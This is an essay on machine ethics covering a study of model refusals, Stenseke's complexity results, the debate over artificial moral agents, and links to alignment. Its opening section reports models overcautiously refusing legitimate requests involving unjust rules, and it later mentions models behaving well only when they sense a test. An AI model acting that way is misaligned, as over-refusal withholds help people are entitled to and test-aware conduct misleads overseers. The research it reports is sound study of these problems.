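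Across 18 configurations, models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests involving defeated rules and 4.2% of those involving sound ones, so the reasons against a rule made some difference. But in about three quarters of the defeated-rule cases, models either refused or offered sympathy and general information that did not let the user do what they had asked about. Many of the requests called for information that could be dangerous if misused, such as how to get past a security system. Among the requests that did not, models still failed to help 59.6% of the time.

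The models often discussed the reason that defeated the rule. GPT-5.4 classified the replies without information about which model had written them, and it identified such a discussion in 57.5% of the replies about defeated rules and in 56.5% of the refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can reason about whether a rule deserves to be followed, but that this reasoning does not control whether they refuse.

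Their figures imply that whether a model discussed the reason against a rule made almost no difference to how likely it was to help. Of every 1,000 replies about defeated rules, about 575 discussed the reason and 754 were refusals, with 426 doing both. So 149 of the 575 replies that discussed the reason were helpful (26%), compared with 97 of the other 425 (23%).

This result needs caution because a reply counted as discussing the reason even if it concluded that the rule was sound, so some of the refusals may have followed from the model's own judgement. Two people also checked a sample and found that GPT-5.4 had counted too many replies as discussing the reason. If many of the 575 replies merely expressed sympathy, the true connection between discussing the reason and helping could be stronger than measured.

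Refusing after recognising that a rule is bad is not always a mistake. A model usually cannot check the user's story, and someone who wants to harass a tenant could describe himself as the victim of an unjust rule. A cautious adviser might accept that the rule would be unjust if the story were true and still decline to help. GPT-5.4 classified about 70% of the unhelpful replies as mentioning some harm unrelated to the rule, though the researchers think this figure is too high. The study also has no human baseline, and Lazar would like to find out how many of the requests would get useful answers on an online forum.

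The differences between models suggest that training has a large effect. The five versions of GPT-5.4 helped with only 8% to 11% of the requests involving defeated rules. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but also with 33.5% of those involving sound rules, and Pattison and colleagues regard it as permissive rather than discerning. That judgment depends on whether discernment is measured by the difference between the two rates or by their ratio. Grok 4's rates differ by 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average of about 20. But it was less than twice as likely to help with a defeated rule as with a sound one, while models on average were nearly six times as likely.

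If training has simply made a model reluctant to help anyone break a rule, its discussion of an unjust rule may sound thoughtful and sincere but have had no effect on its decision. Likewise, a permissive model might explain at length why the journalist deserves help when it would have given the same help to someone evading a fair rule.

Giving advice is also a limited kind of conduct. A model that runs a hospital kitchen might say that hiding tablets in patients' food is wrong and still order them crushed into the porridge. Researchers could test for this by asking the model for its judgement in one conversation and having it run the kitchen in another, with instructions that favour hiding the tablets. They could then repeat the test with patients who had asked for their tablets to be hidden. If the model's judgement guides its conduct, it should hide the tablets only for the patients who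 asked.

The result would still hold only if the model behaves on the ward as it does in the test. Lazar mentions that models' awareness of being evaluated is an obstacle to testing more extreme cases of unjust rules. A model that recognised the kitchen as a test might leave the porridge alone because it expected someone to be checking, as Kant's shopkeeper might charge a fair price to protect his reputation.

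## Whether machine ethics is a discipline of its own

A field can be separate from its neighbours because it has its own subject matter, its own methods, or results that they could not have reached. Such results are the strongest evidence of a separate field. Epidemiologists study the same diseases as other doctors, but they compare large groups of people. In the 1950s this allowed them to show that smoking causes lung cancer, which a doctor seeing one patient at a time could suspect but not establish.

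The case for treating machine ethics as a discipline of its own has to rest mainly on its methods and results. It does have its own subject matter, since no older field had to work out how a robot should respond when a patient refuses medication. But that is weak support, because programming a lift also involves deciding whom to collect first, and nobody thinks that calls for a separate discipline.

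### The precedent of computer ethics

Philosophers had much the same argument about computer ethics, the study of how people should use computers. In 1985 James Moor, who later distinguished the four kinds of ethical agent, wrote that computers create policy vacuums by letting people do new things before anyone has decided what rules should apply. Filling a vacuum may also require clarifying a confused concept. To protect computer programs, for example, legislators must decide whether a program is more like a book, which copyright covers, or an industrial process, which a patent might cover.

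Walter Maner, who had begun teaching the subject in the 1970s, went further and argued that some ethical problems would not exist without computers and have no satisfactory parallel elsewhere. One of his examples is a programmer who steals a fraction of a cent from each of a vast number of bank accounts. Deborah Johnson thought instead that computers produce new species of old moral problems. On her view, taking fractions of a cent is still theft, even if no victim loses enough to notice.

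Computer ethics later acquired textbooks, conferences and journals, but no new basic moral principle. In *From machine ethics to computational ethics*, Segun (2020) describes computer ethics as a part of applied ethics, in which philosophers usually apply existing theories to issues such as privacy and property. Johnson therefore seems to have been right about the principles. Moor was right that there was still plenty to do, because a principle against theft does not settle whether a program should be treated as a book or a process.

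If machine ethics follows this precedent, it could last as a field without any problems unique to it. But computer ethicists wrote rules for people, who could interpret a vague rule sensibly. A machine ethicist may have to supply the interpretation as well.

### What a machine adds to the problem

A hospital can tell its nurses to do whatever causes the least harm and leave them to work out what that means. Segun points out that someone programming the same principle into a machine has to say what counts as least harm. The programmer would have to decide, for instance, whether one broken wrist is worse than ten bruises. Anderson and Anderson thought that having to be this precise would be good for moral philosophy, and they quote Daniel Dennett's remark in a 2006 talk that "AI makes Philosophy honest."

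Language models have weakened this argument. A developer can now give a model the hospital's vague instruction in English, and the model will interpret it without anyone having specified how. The need for precision has partly moved from programming the machine to testing it, since a researcher who writes a rubric still has to say what a good answer contains.

Machines also have to decide in the time available. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) studies moral problems using complexity theory, which measures how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. One of its results concerns an agent that aims for the best outcome and can do more than one thing.

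Suppose a care robot must choose, from a list of possible tasks, the combination that will do the most good. Stenseke simplifies the problem by giving the agent an oracle that instantly reports how good the outcome of any plan would be. If the robot could do only one task, it would ask the oracle about each in turn, so 30 tasks would take 30 questions. If it could do several, asking about each task separately would not be enough, because tasks interact. Giving a patient a sedative may be good, and so may taking him for a walk, but doing both may end in a fall.

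Unless the robot already has information about which tasks interact, any combination could be the best, so it has to check them all. Each task can be in the plan or out of it, so *n* tasks give 2ⁿ − 1 plans, excluding the plan of doing nothing. The order may matter too, since a walk before the sedative is safer than a walk after it.

| Tasks available | Plans of one or two tasks | Plans of any length | Plans of any length, counting order |
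|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 465 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10³² |

With 30 tasks, a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about one second if the order of the tasks made no difference, and about 23 million billion years if it did. Real robots face a harder problem because they have no oracle and must predict the outcomes themselves, which Stenseke shows can also be intractable. He finds similar difficulties for machines that follow rules or learn virtues, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

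This is true if a perfect machine is one that always finds the best option, but it is less discouraging for machines that only need to be good. Most tasks on a ward barely affect one another, so a robot that checked only the likely interactions could usually find a good plan quickly. Stenseke himself describes a trade-off between the best decision and one that is good enough for the time available.

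The result also applies to humans. A nurse with 30 possible tasks faces the same number of plans, and Stenseke suggests that this limits what a moral theory can reasonably expect of anyone who follows it. Many utilitarians would reply that their theory is an account of what makes a plan best, not of how to find it. The calculation still supports them in separating the two. Because it came from computer science, it counts in favour of a distinctive method, though what we learned from it is about ethics in general.

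Experiment is the other method that machines make possible. Psychologists already run experiments on people's moral judgements, but they cannot give someone the same case 20 times without the person remembering earlier attempts. Researchers can do this with a language model, and they can also alter its internal activity or retrain it on different principles. Stenseke complained that machine ethics had no benchmarks for comparing one system with another. Several now exist for language models, but they mostly measure how well a model meets a standard, not whether the standard is correct.

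### Moral machines or safe ones

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the field takes its principles from moral philosophy and its practical work from safety engineering. Roman Yampolskiy recommended safety engineering and called machine ethics "a wrong approach" in the title of a paper. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, develop the criticism by examining why machine ethicists want to build machines that reason morally without human input at the time.

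One common reason for giving robots moral reasoning is that they will inevitably work in places where moral questions arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that working in such a place is different from having a moral role there. A therapy dog in a care home needs training but not moral reasoning. An AI system called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the person who took the call still makes the decision.

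Another reason given for building moral machines is that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people. But guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors also prevent injuries, and nobody calls mowers or lifts moral. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think machine ethicists who only want to prevent harm should call their machines safe, and worry that the word "moral" encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them.

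Machine ethicists also argue that complex robots will behave unpredictably, so they must be able to judge new situations themselves. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that we can restrict where such machines operate. Nobody knew what move AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, would make next, but this was harmless because it could only play Go. They also find it odd to promise the public a machine that is both unpredictable and trustworthy, though they accept that we sometimes trust unpredictable people.

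They are equally doubtful that machines should stop people from misusing them. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. They also say that judging whether machines reason better than we do about morality would require a moral standard we can know to be correct. Even if machines did reason better, people who relied on them might lose the ability to think morally for themselves.

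"Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2019) concludes that machine ethicists now have the burden of proof to justify building such agents, and it recommends a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Their argument is convincing about lawn mowers, but safety alone does not cover the medication case. A robot that forced a heart tablet on an unwilling patient might prevent serious harm but would still wrong her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that ethics is more than safety. They could say that the robot should always fetch a nurse, but when none is free, either the robot takes some account of the patient's right to refuse or its designers have decided the matter in advance.

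The breathalyser example also seems to support the other side. The car in their example has no moral reasoning, and it applies a sensible rule without detecting that this driver has an overwhelming reason to break it. Perhaps the remedy is a button that lets her override the device, but the example gives little reason to prefer devices that cannot recognise an emergency.

### The replies

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Adam Poulsen and a group of machine ethicists and commentators answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins's critique reason by reason. They reply separately and do not all share the reasons that van Wynsberghe and Robbins attribute to the field. One contributor objects that the pair's conception of artificial moral agents is "too narrow and one-sided" because they assume that such agents would have to be moral agents in the way that people are. For engineers,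 this contributor says, moral reasoning can simply mean choosing between options under constraints that people would generally recognise as moral.

This definition makes the project much easier to defend but also brings it closer to engineering. By this definition, a care robot that kept its voice down at night would be reasoning morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that if machine ethicists mean so little by "moral", they should use another word.

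Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan defend the field in more detail. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, report that Formosa and Ryan accept that most potentially harmful machines do not need moral reasoning, but argue that some do, depending on the context. For example, a driverless car may have to brake in an emergency before a person could make the decision.

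Sison and Redín answer that people decided to put such cars on the road and could decide otherwise. This is correct, but Formosa and Ryan still have a worthwhile conditional argument that if we use machines in situations where nobody can step in, the machines will need some way to respond to what matters morally. Deciding how much room to give a cyclist may be a better example than emergency braking, since a car that brakes as hard as it can in an emergency will usually do the right thing. When slowing down for a cyclist would delay the passengers and the traffic behind, a driverless car has to weigh the cyclist's risk against their convenience, and it has to make this choice constantly.

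Sison and Redín side with van Wynsberghe and Robbins, but for a reason drawn from Aristotle. They say a machine can choose the means to a goal but not the goal itself, and that a moral agent needs judgement about life as a whole, not just one area of it. This moves the dispute from whether anyone has a good reason to try to make machines ethical back to whether machines can be ethical.

Language models have since made it much harder to follow the advice to restrict a machine's context. That advice works well for a program that only plays Go, but people buy language models because they will discuss anything, including whether to stop visiting a parent with dementia. A language model may not be a moral agent, but its developer still has to decide how it should answer such questions.

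### A separate computational ethics

Segun thinks the name "machine ethics" covers too much and proposes dividing the field into three. Robot ethics would deal with how people should design and treat robots, including whether robots have rights. Machine ethics would study which moral principles suit a machine and whether it could be a moral agent. Computational ethics would consist of writing and testing the programs.

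A robot ethicist might ask whether a driverless car should exist, while a machine ethicist might ask how a utilitarian car would behave in a dilemma. A computational ethicist would have to produce an algorithm that follows the chosen principle and works in traffic. Segun expects the computational ethicist to know moral philosophy, logic, programming and knowledge representation, the study of how to express facts and concepts in a form that a computer can use.

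Segun considers the objection that computer scientists already do the work of computational ethics. He answers that it needs a rich knowledge of ethics that perhaps only a moral philosopher has. This is a good reason for philosophers and programmers to work together, but less obviously a reason for a new field. Segun's own examples make the boundary with machine ethics hard to see. He credits the Andersons with showing the practical value of computational ethics, yet they built their programs under the name of machine ethics and did much to establish that field. Trying to write the programs exposed gaps in the theory, and dividing the theory from the programming might lose this most distinctive part of their approach.

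### What researchers disagree about

In *Perspectives about artificial moral agents* (2021), Andreia Martinho, Adam Poulsen and colleagues surveyed scholars who work on ethics and AI. They used Q-methodology, in which each participant sorts the same set of statements according to how strongly they agree with each one compared with the others. A statistical analysis then groups together people who sorted the statements in similar ways. Five perspectives emerged:

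- Machine ethics is the way forward.
- It is safer, and sufficient, to verify that machines behave ethically.
- Machines should be morally uncertain and guided by human values, to avoid a moral catastrophe.
- Machines cannot be moral, because morality is exclusively human.
- Machines could be better moral agents than people.

Q-methodology identifies which combinations of opinions exist, not how common they are, so the survey cannot establish which of the five is the majority view. It does show that participants disagreed about the field's purpose as well as its methods. Doctors, by contrast, disagree about treatments, but few doubt that the aim is to treat patients. Someone who thinks machines cannot be moral may publish on machine ethics and object to the work of someone in the same field who expects machines to surpass us.

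Martinho and colleagues suggest that the trouble arises partly because people see machine ethics as a project for the distant future and not as a kind of applied ethics. If so, ordinary cases such as the care robot might narrow the disagreement but would not remove it, because philosophers such as Sparrow object to the idea of an ethical machine even when its task is modest.

### Whether the field has changed ethical theory

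Anderson and Anderson predicted that trying to program ethics would advance ethics and perhaps produce new theories. Their best evidence is the principle their program learned for deciding when a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson says this result supports Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium and Ross's view that failing to prevent harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit.

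The support is fairly weak in both cases. A tidy principle drawn from experts' judgements need not be true, and the experts may already have agreed with Ross, in which case the program would have recovered his view from their answers. Stating a principle that was only implicit before is still a contribution to medical ethics, but human ethics could have reached it without the program, since a philosopher with enough time could have worked it out by hand from the same cases.

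Van Wynsberghe and Robbins deny that building moral machines helps us understand human morality, because people do not reason by applying ethical theories. Experiments suggest that emotion and irrelevant details of a situation influence people's moral judgements. This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to learn how people think. The Andersons mainly hope to learn what is right, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much how people actually reach their judgements.

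Lazar has moved from scepticism about the technical field to a version of the Andersons' hope. Until about the middle of 2022, he writes, he mostly thought the field was "a waste of time". Researchers were translating Kant's categorical imperative into programming languages or training systems on people's verdicts about runaway trolleys, but the systems could not detect even the most obvious moral features of a situation. In 2019 he had won funding for a small project on AI and moral skill, but the machines were then so poor that even minimal moral competence seemed a hopeless aim. He changed his mind after his first conversations with ChatGPT, which were all about moral cases.

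Lazar now thinks language models can be used to test moral theories. Philosophers distinguish between a criterion of right action, which says what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which says how to choose. A utilitarian might hold that the right act is always the one with the best results, but that people should decide by following ordinary rules because they are bad at calculating results. Until recently, nobody could observe an agent that followed only one of them.

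He compares this to a 2023 Anthropic paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. The paper describes training models with feedback based on written principles, either specific or as general as doing what is best for humanity. The general principle discouraged several kinds of bad behaviour that it did not mention, but specific principles gave finer control over particular harms.

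Such experiments can show which decision procedure works better for a certain kind of machine. They are less useful for testing a criterion of rightness. If a model trained to maximise well-being behaved terribly, a utilitarian could say that it was bad at maximising well-being. The researchers would also need a standard from outside the experiment to judge its behaviour terrible.

Lazar asks whether we would learn anything about the basis of moral concepts if models trained in different ways came to represent those concepts similarly. We might, but the models learn from much the same human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence of anything beyond agreement in that writing. He also asks whether a machine that judged well without feeling anything would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. It would count only against versions that require the judge to have feelings.

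Machines have given ethical theorists new questions and a new kind of evidence, but they have not yet led to a new theory with many supporters or caused theorists to abandon an old one. However, serious experiments with capable models are only a few years old, and Lazar says philosophers will have to change their habits before the subject fulfils its promise.

### Machine ethics and alignment

AI alignment began with the narrower-sounding aim of making AI systems do what people want or value. Lazar defines it much more broadly, saying that an aligned agent "responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it". He means this to cover people as well as machines, and thinks most disputes about alignment are really about which reasons apply to an agent or what counts as an appropriate response. On this definition, machine ethics and alignment have the same central question.

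Much of the work has accordingly moved to AI companies and conferences. By 2026, the most influential attempts to say how a machine should behave were probably the documents that AI companies write for their own models, and the companies used post-training to do the job that the Andersons had given to a learned principle. Tests of moral reasoning were appearing at the main AI conferences. Lazar spent six months at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI has helped fund his work. He describes his own research in terms of alignment and moral competence, and mostly reserves "machine ethics" for the older projects.

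Alignment research also includes much that is not ethics. Even if everybody agreed on how a model should behave, its developers would still have to make it behave that way, check whether they had succeeded, and limit the damage if they had not. Conversely, some questions from machine ethics are still studied mainly by philosophers. A company can train a model to respect a patient's refusal without deciding whether the model is a moral agent or could feel remorse.

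Some people who worry mainly about human extinction think alignment needs little moral philosophy, because killing everyone is obviously wrong. Lazar replies that a system might face harder choices, such as comparing a tiny chance of an enormous catastrophe with a near certainty of ordinary harm, or choosing when every option carries some risk of extinction. Philosophers disagree about how to make such comparisons, so an engineer would have to decide what counts as making them well before training a model to do it.

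More powerful systems may raise questions that the care robot does not. Lazar's group accepts a model's moral views if they are reasonable, including some unattractive ones, such as a libertarianism based on selfish non-interference. We tolerate that view in a neighbour, but Lazar doubts that we should accept it in a superintelligent machine. One alternative is to give the machine a demanding conception of moral truth. He calls this building a "loving machine god", and it ought to terrify anyone who holds a different conception. He prefers to treat such a machine as liberals treat the state, using a principle that political philosophers worked out for governments. This means limiting its power and requiring it to justify its actions in terms that the people subject to it could not reasonably reject.
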